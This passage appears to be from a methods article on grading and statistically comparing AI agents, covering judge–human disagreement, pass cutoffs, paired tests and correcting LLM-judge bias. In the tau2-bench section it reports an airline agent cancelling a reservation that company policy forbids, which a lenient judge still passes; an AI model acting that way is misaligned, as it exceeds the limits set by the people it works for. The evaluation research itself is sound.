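If an agent's successes are all worth 1.00 and its failures all worth 0.75, two gradings will differ on 27% of the failures and almost none of the successes. If an agent's successes barely pass and its failures fall far short, the gradings will differ mostly on the successes.

In the mazes, a run succeeds only if it gets the highest possible score. On an eight-step route, the average failed run of the seven models compared earlier would stop about three to five steps short. A grader can therefore turn a success into a failure by missing one move, but would have to wrongly credit several moves to turn a typical failure into a success.

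In Zhu's results, moving the cutoff changed how often the judge was wrong about whether an answer passed, even though its verdicts on the individual elements stayed the same. The judge gave the wrong pass-or-fail verdict on about 4% of the answers when the pass mark was four elements out of ten, and on 10% when it was six. The average answer contained 5.5 elements, which put many more answers within one element of the higher mark.

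Pass-or-fail verdicts can also change often when scores barely change on average. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026), a language-model judge graded 2,778 exam questions two or three times each. The average standard deviation of a question's scores was at most 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the verdict changed for 6.2% of the multiple-choice questions and 6.6% of the fill-in-the-blank ones. Either tiny score changes near the cutoff or large changes on a few questions could explain this. If scores changed only for the 6.2% of multiple-choice questions whose verdicts changed, the average standard deviation for those questions could have been almost 0.15.

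*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that unstable verdicts are concentrated in certain items. Two judges repeatedly judged which of two answers was better in 29 tasks. Their verdicts flipped about 14% of the time on average, but many never changed, while others were close to random. These comparisons have no score cutoff, but choosing between two equally good answers is much like grading a run at the cutoff.

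Human graders can disagree about whether a run passes even when one of them scores it well above the cutoff. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had at least two people grade each of 106 web-browsing runs. Their scores for how well the agent had worked differed by 0.21 on average, so with a cutoff of 0.8, even a run that one person scored 1.0 could easily fail with another. Agreement (kappa) was 0.36 for the labels calculated from these scores and 0.45 when the same people judged directly whether the agent had worked correctly.

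### A judge that passes failures

On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, graders disagreed far more often about failures than about successes. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* compares two ways of grading 2,160 runs by airline and retail agents. The benchmark's own scoring checks the final database and the agent's actions against the correct ones. The other grader, a language-model judge (gpt-4.1-mini), reads the conversation and the tool calls but isn't given the correct answer or the company's policy.

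In one run, a customer asks for a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids, and the agent cancels the reservation anyway. The conversation is polite and ends smoothly, so the judge passes the run. The benchmark's scoring fails it because the reservation should still exist. Over all the runs, the verdicts were:

| | Judge: success | Judge: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: success | 1,136 | 17 |
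| Benchmark: failure | 929 | 78 |

The judge disagrees with 1.5% of the runs that the benchmark scores as successes and 92% of those that the benchmark scores as failures. The benchmark's scoring disagrees with 45% of the runs that the judge calls successes and 18% of those that the judge calls failures. The same verdicts can therefore show more disagreement about failures or about successes, depending only on which grader's verdicts define the two groups.

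The human labels mostly agreed with the benchmark's scoring. Two annotators labeled 120 of the runs without seeing any automatic verdict, then settled their disagreements. Their final labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly matched the benchmark's scoring on an estimated 82% of all runs and the judge's verdicts on 58%. Marking every run as a pass would have matched the human labels on 57%, almost as often as the judge did.

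The judge passed incorrect work in about 40% of all runs and failed correct work in about 2%. The benchmark's scoring failed correct work (11%) somewhat more often than it passed incorrect work (7%).

The paper's author and a colleague assigned these labels, so they are less independent than an outside team's would be. But the benchmark's lead over the judge on task correctness was slightly larger, at 28 points, when the analysis kept only the labels on which both annotators had agreed from the start. The evidence is much weaker on whether the agent followed the company's policy. The annotators often disagreed about this, and neither automatic method matched their labels better than marking every run compliant would have.

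A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed the direction of the errors. Without the policy, it passed incorrect work in 13% of runs and failed correct work in another 13%. With the policy, it passed no incorrect work in the sample, but it failed 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered fully correct.

Rosset and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in an existing judge of web agents. On one set of 140 runs, the judge passed fewer of the failures (10%, down from 45%) but failed more of the successes (44%, up from 24%). In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) also found that, on runs that nearly every judging method got wrong, one judge model tended to fail correct work and another tended to pass incorrect work. Human annotators had labeled 53% of the full set of 931 runs as successes, so a rare label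 is unlikely to explain these tendencies.

People can be too lenient as well. When Rosset and colleagues showed their annotators an automatic verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 34 of their verdicts on task success, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator had at first trusted an agent's search for the cheapest used Porsche 911 meeting certain conditions because the agent had set the right filters, but the results showed a cheaper car than the one it chose.

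In a run like that, the grader has to miss only one flaw to pass a failure. A maze grader is in a different position, because it has to establish the whole route before it can report a success. (Some annotators may also have deferred to the verifier, so the 31 changes are not all necessarily corrections.)

### Judges looking for a mistake

The question a judge is asked can also affect which outcome it disputes. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, language models judged 47 failed and 10 successful runs by a coding agent without knowing which were which. For each run, they identified the first mistake or answered that there was none.

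GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each found a mistake in 46 of the 47 failed runs, but also in 8 of the 10 successful ones. If finding a mistake counted as a failing grade, each model would disagree with the benchmark's tests on 80% of the successful runs and 2% of the failed ones. Two older models were less one-sided. GPT-5.5 found mistakes in 36 of the failed runs and 4 of the successful ones, and o3 found them in 34 and 3.

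However, an agent can make an error and correct it later, so a judge that finds a mistake in a run wouldn't necessarily call the run a failure. The result is better evidence of how readily these judges find fault than of how they would label success. Still, a human annotator and Claude Opus 5.5 each flagged at most one of the ten successes, though they followed the same rules and saw the runs in a different format.

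Ten successes is also a small sample, and the two GPT-6 judges don't provide independent evidence, because they gave the same answer on 52 of the 57 runs. But the pattern recurred with a second, weaker coding agent, where both judges flagged all 10 successes and 59 of the 60 failures.

The study also tested whether the flagged steps did any harm. It restarted the agent many times from just before and just after a flagged step in a failed run and compared the success rates. At 67% of the flagged steps tested, the agent's chance of success didn't drop. Some flags on successful runs may likewise mark steps that look wrong but do no harm.

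### Random error and different standards

A grader that makes a random error may well give a different verdict when it grades the same run again. But two graders that apply different standards can keep disagreeing however many times they regrade the run, because one accepts something that the other counts as a failure.

Having each grader score the same runs more than once shows how much of the disagreement between graders is random. On τ²-bench, the judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of the runs, and the benchmark's scoring follows a fixed rule. The judge and the benchmark disagreed on 44% of the runs, but random variation in the judge can explain disagreement on at most about 2% of them.

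GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer in all three passes on 19 of 20 runs, which suggests that random variation isn't the main reason it finds so many mistakes. In the maze study, Davidson and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which lets a model's output vary, so a lower temperature might remove some of the disagreements among gpt-4.1's own gradings.

The direction of the disagreements can also help distinguish random errors from different standards. If random errors are equally likely on successes and failures, two equally accurate graders should disagree about as often in one direction as in the other, like the 95 and 95 in the earlier table. If half the runs truly succeed, this holds even when one grader makes more errors. About half the τ²-bench runs succeeded by the benchmark's scoring, so counts of 929 and 17 are very hard to explain by such errors. But uneven counts don't prove that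 standards differ, because random errors can also be one-sided, as with the misread maze steps.

Graders with different standards can still rank runs in the same order. *SoK* (2026), a paper on grading legal answers, points out that two sets of grades can be perfectly correlated even if one is always three points higher. That difference doesn't change the ranking, but it can change which runs pass. Suppose a strict grader passes 40 of 100 runs, and a lenient one passes the same 40 and 10 more. They disagree on 20% of the successes and none of the failures if the lenient grader is the reference, but on none of the successes and 17% of the failures if the strict grader is.

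Disagreements caused by different standards often involve particular rules. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found this in essays for the Thai bar exam. The human examiners agreed with each other less than a panel of language models did, but the gap came from three of the 15 items, where the grading regulations give no guidance. On the other 12, the two panels were about equally consistent. One examiner read the unclear rule more strictly than the other two, and 22 of 26 language models scored in or near the range of the more lenient pair.

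A kappa well below 0 can also be a sign that graders apply different standards, since independent random errors normally only pull kappa towards 0. In *Autorubric*, kappa was −0.385 for a criterion about partial explanations, because the judge tended to give credit where the human grader had not.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives the example of a judge that always prefers the first of two answers, whatever they contain. It would reach the same verdict every time it graded the same pair in the same order, even when that verdict was wrong. Swapping the order of the answers would expose this bias, as would comparing the verdicts with labels known to be correct.

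Zhu recommends reporting how often a judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects each item on a checklist, which requires correct labels. Repeating one prompt measures only random variation, so an evaluator also has to vary the wording of the judge's instructions to find out whether verdicts depend on it. For the mazes, people would establish the true routes in a sample of dialogues, and each model would then grade those dialogues several times with differently worded instructions. The true routes would show whether a stable disagreement comes from a grader's mistake. On the three bar-exam items, even careful labels couldn't show which examiner was right until someone decided what the rule should be.

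## How to analyse and report both measures

In this invented example, two agents for office work, A and B, each attempt the same 50 tasks five times, for 250 runs per agent. Every task has five equally weighted checks, so a run can score 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

### Choosing the main measure in advance

The evaluator should first write a plan that states the main measure and the cutoff. For an agent that will work unattended, the success rate with a cutoff of 1 is a sensible main measure, and the mean score can be a secondary one. The plan should also specify the statistical test and how to average repeated runs.

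These choices have to come before the results because each extra analysis is another chance of a false positive. With five possible cutoffs and the mean score, the evaluator could run six tests. If A and B were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be

$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.26$$

If there is no real difference and each measure is tested at the 5% level, the chance that at least one test is significant would be about 10% for independent tests. Tests on the same runs tend to agree, so the true chance is lower. If the scores are normal and half the runs pass the cutoff, the test statistics for the mean score and the success rate have a correlation of about 0.8, and the chance is about 8%. Trying more cutoffs raises it further.

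Publishing such a plan in advance is called pre-registration. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose it for AI evaluations because developers have an incentive to pick metrics and analyses that flatter their systems. Their protocol lets evaluators change the plan if they document and justify the change. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a paper on when agents should act or hold back, describes a simpler version in which the criteria and thresholds were fixed before anyone inspected the corresponding results.

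An evaluator who wants to give both measures equal status can correct for running two tests. Under Holm's method, the smaller p-value must be at most 0.025 to be significant. If it is, the larger p-value is significant if it is at most 0.05.

Comparing many agents creates the same problem on a larger scale. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, handle it by shuffling the agents' labels within each task, calculating the test statistic for every pair of agents, and recording the largest. A difference then counts as real only if it is large compared with the largest ones that chance produces. In their simulations with ten equally good agents, this method found a false difference 3 to 6% of the time. The rate was 11 to 24% when Holm's method was applied only to the comparisons made while moving down the ranking, because the leader in each comparison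 had already been picked for its high score. The same shuffling would work for several measures or cutoffs, and it allows for the correlation between them.

### Averaging runs within tasks

The invented agents produce these successes:

| Number of tasks | A's successes on each | B's successes on each |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 12 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 9 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 4 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

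A succeeds in 85 runs (34%) and B in 100 (40%). Their mean scores are 0.58 and 0.66.

For each task, the evaluator subtracts A's success rate from B's. The difference is 0.6 on nine tasks, −0.6 on four and 0 on the other 37. The average is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.303, so the standard error is $0.303/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.043$. A paired t test gives a p-value of 0.17, and the 95% interval runs from −3 to 15 percentage points. (A permutation test that swaps the agents' results on whole tasks gives 0.27. Only 13 tasks show any difference, and B leads on nine of them.)

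Suppose the evaluator instead pairs A's first run on each task with B's first run, the second with the second, and so on, and treats the 250 pairs as independent. If only B succeeds in 29 pairs and only A in 14, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.03, and the evaluator reports a significant improvement. The pairs are not independent, however, because most of B's 29 wins repeat its advantage on the same nine tasks.

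The design effect, also needed for the maze study's grader tests, measures this loss of information. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies it to the differences between two models. Here the correlation between differences on the same task is about 0.42, so the design effect is $1 + 4 \times 0.42 \approx 2.7$, and the 250 pairs contain about as much information as 93 independent pairs.

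Ignoring the pairing is a second mistake that can hide the first. If the evaluator makes both and compares 85 out of 250 with 100 out of 250, the difference is 1.39 standard errors, almost the same as the 1.40 from the correct analysis. Treating the runs as independent makes the standard error too small, while ignoring that both agents faced the same easy and hard tasks makes it too large. The two mistakes nearly cancel in this dataset, but either could dominate in others.

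The same analysis applies to the mean score. If the differences between the agents' average scores on each task have a standard deviation of 0.19, B's lead of 0.08 has a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.13 and a p-value of 0.004. The difference is therefore significant on the secondary measure but not on the main one, and an evaluator who chose the measure after seeing the results could easily have reported this as the main finding.

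The evaluator has to apply the cutoff to each score before averaging. If the evaluator first averaged the scores on each task and then counted tasks with an average of 1, A and B would both get 12 out of 50, and the six-point gap in their success rates would disappear.

### More runs or more tasks

The conclusion also depends on whether the evaluator is asking about these 50 tasks or about office tasks like them. For these 50 tasks alone, only the variation between runs matters, so the standard error of the difference in success rates falls to about 0.020 and the p-value is 0.003. B does succeed more often on these tasks, but 50 are too few to show that it would do so on similar ones. NIST points out that two language models can differ significantly on a benchmark but not on the wider population of questions.

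Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs the narrower question needs. If repeated passes through the whole benchmark have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, detecting a difference of $\Delta$ with 80% power at the 0.05 level takes about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

passes per agent. Their median standard deviation on SWE-bench Verified was 1.5 percentage points, so a two-point improvement takes 9 passes and a one-point improvement takes 36. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory makes a model deterministic, didn't remove the variation. Runs still diverged early, and in one example a small change in the wording of the model's reasoning led one run to success and the other to failure.

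For a fixed set of tasks, treating all runs as independent can overstate the noise. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports on a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so results varied on only the other 35. The success rate over 512 runs had an estimated standard deviation of 1.01 percentage points between sessions, compared with 1.75 from the formula for independent runs.

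More runs help much less with the wider question. With ten runs per task instead of five, the standard error in the invented comparison would fall only from 0.043 to 0.040, and even with unlimited runs it would be 0.038. With 100 tasks and five runs each, the standard error would be 0.030. The evaluator would need about 200 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true six-point difference.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, has 89 tasks. Dong and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of its top ten agents. About 23% of 325 pairs of agents on its public leaderboard are too close to tell apart, even though each agent attempts each task at least five times. Treating all 52,104 attempts as independent would make the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be.

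### Analyses that keep more information

The graded scores can show where B's higher mean score comes from in the invented results, which a single cutoff can't do. There are several ways to use them.

#### Success rate, then the score among failures

A two-part analysis compares how often the agents succeed and how far they get when they fail. A's failed runs average 0.36 and B's average 0.43. By the earlier formula for a difference in means, about 0.036 of B's 0.08 lead comes from its extra successes and about 0.044 from its higher scores on failed runs.

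The second comparison understates B's progress because the two agents failed in different runs. On the 13 tasks where their success rates differ, every failed run scored 0.6. A failed 40 times on those tasks and B 25 times, so B's average includes fewer of these near misses. On the 25 tasks that neither agent ever solved, all the runs count, and the averages are 0.29 for A and 0.40 for B. This comparison is fairer, but it should be labelled exploratory because the results determined which tasks it includes.

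*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* reports that giving agents with small and medium-sized models more time made them submit answers more often but lowered the average score of the submitted answers. One explanation is that the extra time let agents submit the results of bad approaches that would otherwise have run out of time. The pattern largely held among configurations that produced answers under every time limit, so the change in which configurations finished probably doesn't fully explain it.

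Researchers can also fit both parts as one statistical model, often called a hurdle model. *A Full Bayesian Model to Handle Structural Ones and Missingness* (2018) does this for a measure of patients' health that often equals exactly 1. One part estimates the probability of a 1, and the other fits a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to the rest. (Agents' scores of exactly 0 would need a third part.)

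Such a model allows finishing and nearly finishing to have different causes. *Extended-support beta regression for [0, 1] responses* (2024) rejects that idea for an experiment on economic decisions, on the grounds that it is implausible for fully rational behaviour to have different causes from very rational behaviour. The three-part model would also have needed 19 or 25 parameters instead of 12. For agents, two parts make more sense when the last check tests a separate skill, such as sending a confirmation, than when it is one more check of the same kind.

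#### An ordinal model

A mean score treats the step from 0.2 to 0.4 as equal to the step from 0.8 to 1. An ordinal model uses only the order of the grades. In the version that *Skewed Score* (2025) uses to compare graders,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score} \le j)}{1 - P(\text{score} \le j)} = c_j - \phi$$

Here $\phi$ is a run's position on an unobserved quality scale, and the $c_j$ are the boundaries between grades on that scale, which the model estimates from the data. To compare agents, the evaluator lets $\phi$ depend on the agent and the task. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a related model that also includes each grader's severity, so that an agent doesn't rank higher just because it had a lenient grader.

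In its basic form, this model assumes that switching from A to B multiplies the odds of reaching a grade by the same factor for every grade. That assumption fails for the invented agents. Over all runs, B's odds of scoring at least 0.2 are 2.7 times A's, but its odds of scoring 1 are only 1.3 times A's. The model would estimate a single factor between these two, which would make B look better at finishing tasks than it is.

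#### Every cutoff at once

The evaluator can avoid choosing one cutoff by showing the success rate at all of them:

| Cutoff | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 96% | 6 points |
| 0.4 | 72% | 84% | 12 points |
| 0.6 | 58% | 68% | 10 points |
| 0.8 | 36% | 42% | 6 points |
| 1 | 34% | 40% | 6 points |

The last column averages 8 points, which equals B's lead in mean score. The two are always equal when the cutoffs are evenly spaced and match the possible scores, so the table shows how the mean score and the success rate are related. Most of B's extra lead comes from reaching the middle grades more often.

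*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends plotting such curves over individual runs. Curves based on each task's average score usually vary more, and here they would hide the gap at the top, as averaging before applying the cutoff did.

B's curve is above A's at every cutoff. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this stochastic dominance. B would therefore rank first under any scoring that gives more credit for passing more checks, however the grades are spaced. If the curves crossed, the ranking would depend on which grades matter more.

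Reading the plot requires only the assumption that a higher grade is better. The curves are still estimates from 50 tasks, so they need error bands calculated with the task as the unit. Picking out the widest gap after seeing the curves brings back the multiple-testing problem.

### Including grading error in the interval

The analysis so far assumes that the grades are correct. If a language model assigned them, its random errors add to the spread of the task differences, so the interval already accounts for them. Errors that favour one agent are a bigger problem, because they shift the whole interval.

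*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a software package that uses a sample graded by people to correct for errors in an LLM judge's scores. The method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average score over all tasks and adds the average difference on the sample (human score minus judge score). The interval includes the uncertainty in both averages.

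Suppose people grade both agents' runs on 30 of the 50 tasks, picked at random, and find B's lead to be 0.03 smaller on average than the judge does. The corrected lead is 0.05. If the human-minus-judge differences have a standard deviation of 0.12 across tasks and are unrelated to the judge's own scores, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19^2}{50} + \frac{0.12^2}{30}} \approx 0.035$$

The 95% interval now runs from about −0.02 to 0.12, so the difference in mean score is no longer significant. Subtracting 0.03 but keeping the old standard error would have made the difference look almost significant, because the old standard error ignores the uncertainty in the 0.03. The success rates need their own correction, since the judge may make different mistakes about finished and unfinished work.

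The correction is still needed when model judges agree well with people. In one of Arawjo's examples, six language models graded 860 student essays on four topics, and their average grades agreed substantially with those of human raters (a weighted kappa of 0.66). The models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the full set of human scores didn't (p = 0.47). The corrected test, with 30 human-graded essays per topic, gave p = 0.31. The models had scored one topic too high and another too low, which the overall agreement figure didn't show.

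A correction can also reveal a real difference. In a simulated example, a judge that preferred long answers scored a plainer writing style 0.08 points lower on a 25-point scale. After correction, the plainer style scored 1.43 points higher.

The benefit of keeping the judge depends on how much ungraded work is left. If people grade $n$ of $N$ tasks and $\rho$ is the correlation between judge and human, the corrected estimate is worth about

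$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2(1 - n/N)}$$

human-graded tasks. In the invented example $\rho^2$ is about 0.7, so the 30 tasks are worth about 42. They already involve 300 of the 500 runs, so it may be simpler for people to grade the rest as well. With 1,000 tasks, the same 30 would be worth over 90.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-graded items per condition and a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4. Evaluators shouldn't tune the judge on those items, because that would make its errors look smaller than they are. The package can't yet combine this correction with repeated runs, so evaluators would have to enter one average per task and agent.

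Arawjo also warns against using bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, with fewer than 100 items. In simulations, most versions were too narrow, and for paired pass-or-fail data none reached its stated coverage even at 100 items. Resampling is the obvious way to draw error bands on the plot of all cutoffs, but with 50 tasks those bands are probably too narrow.

### What to conclude in each case

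When both measures significantly favour the same agent, the evaluator can say that it finishes more tasks and scores higher on average. The two results aren't independent, because they come from the same runs and a grader's bias could produce both. A significant gain in success rate may also be too small to justify the price of a more expensive agent. If the measures significantly favour different agents, neither is better overall. One finishes more often and the other gets further when it fails, so the choice depends on what happens to unfinished work.

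In the invented results before the grading correction, only the graded measure is significant. The evaluator could write: "B scored 0.08 higher on average (95% interval 0.03 to 0.13). Its success rate was 6 points higher, but the interval runs from −3 to 15 points, so we can't tell whether it would finish more tasks of this kind." It would be wrong to write that B gets further but finishes no more often, since the data are compatible with a large gain in finished tasks. It would also be wrong to replace the planned main measure with the mean score because the mean score gave a lower p-value.

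A very high or very low success rate makes this result more likely. Dong and colleagues rescored runs on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. When a pass meant matching the median human contestant, the top ten models were statistically tied. The contest scores separated them into three groups, because nearly half of all runs beat the median contestant and pass/fail scoring didn't record by how much. Partial credit capped at the median contestant's level also left the models tied, so a graded score helps with very strong agents only if it measures performance above the pass mark.

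If two agents differ significantly only on the binary measure, the evaluator should look at the failed runs first. The agent that succeeds more often may get less far when it fails, or the failures' scores may vary so much that the difference in mean scores is not significant. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, Dong and colleagues found that medals separated the top ten agents into four groups and the graded score separated them into three, partly because a few extreme results made the graded score noisy. If the evaluator chose the binary measure in advance, its result still supports the claim that one agent finishes the task more often. If the evaluator chose the cutoff afterwards, and the difference is significant there but nearly disappears at the neighbouring cutoffs, the result is much weaker evidence.

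When neither difference is significant, the intervals show how large a difference the evaluation could have missed. With standard errors like those in the invented dataset, an evaluation has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 12 points in success rate or 0.07 in mean score. If a 5-point gain in success rate would change which agent a company buys, that evaluation is too small to guide the choice. The evaluator should decide before the first run how large a difference would matter, and can call the agents practically equal only if the intervals exclude every difference of that size or larger.
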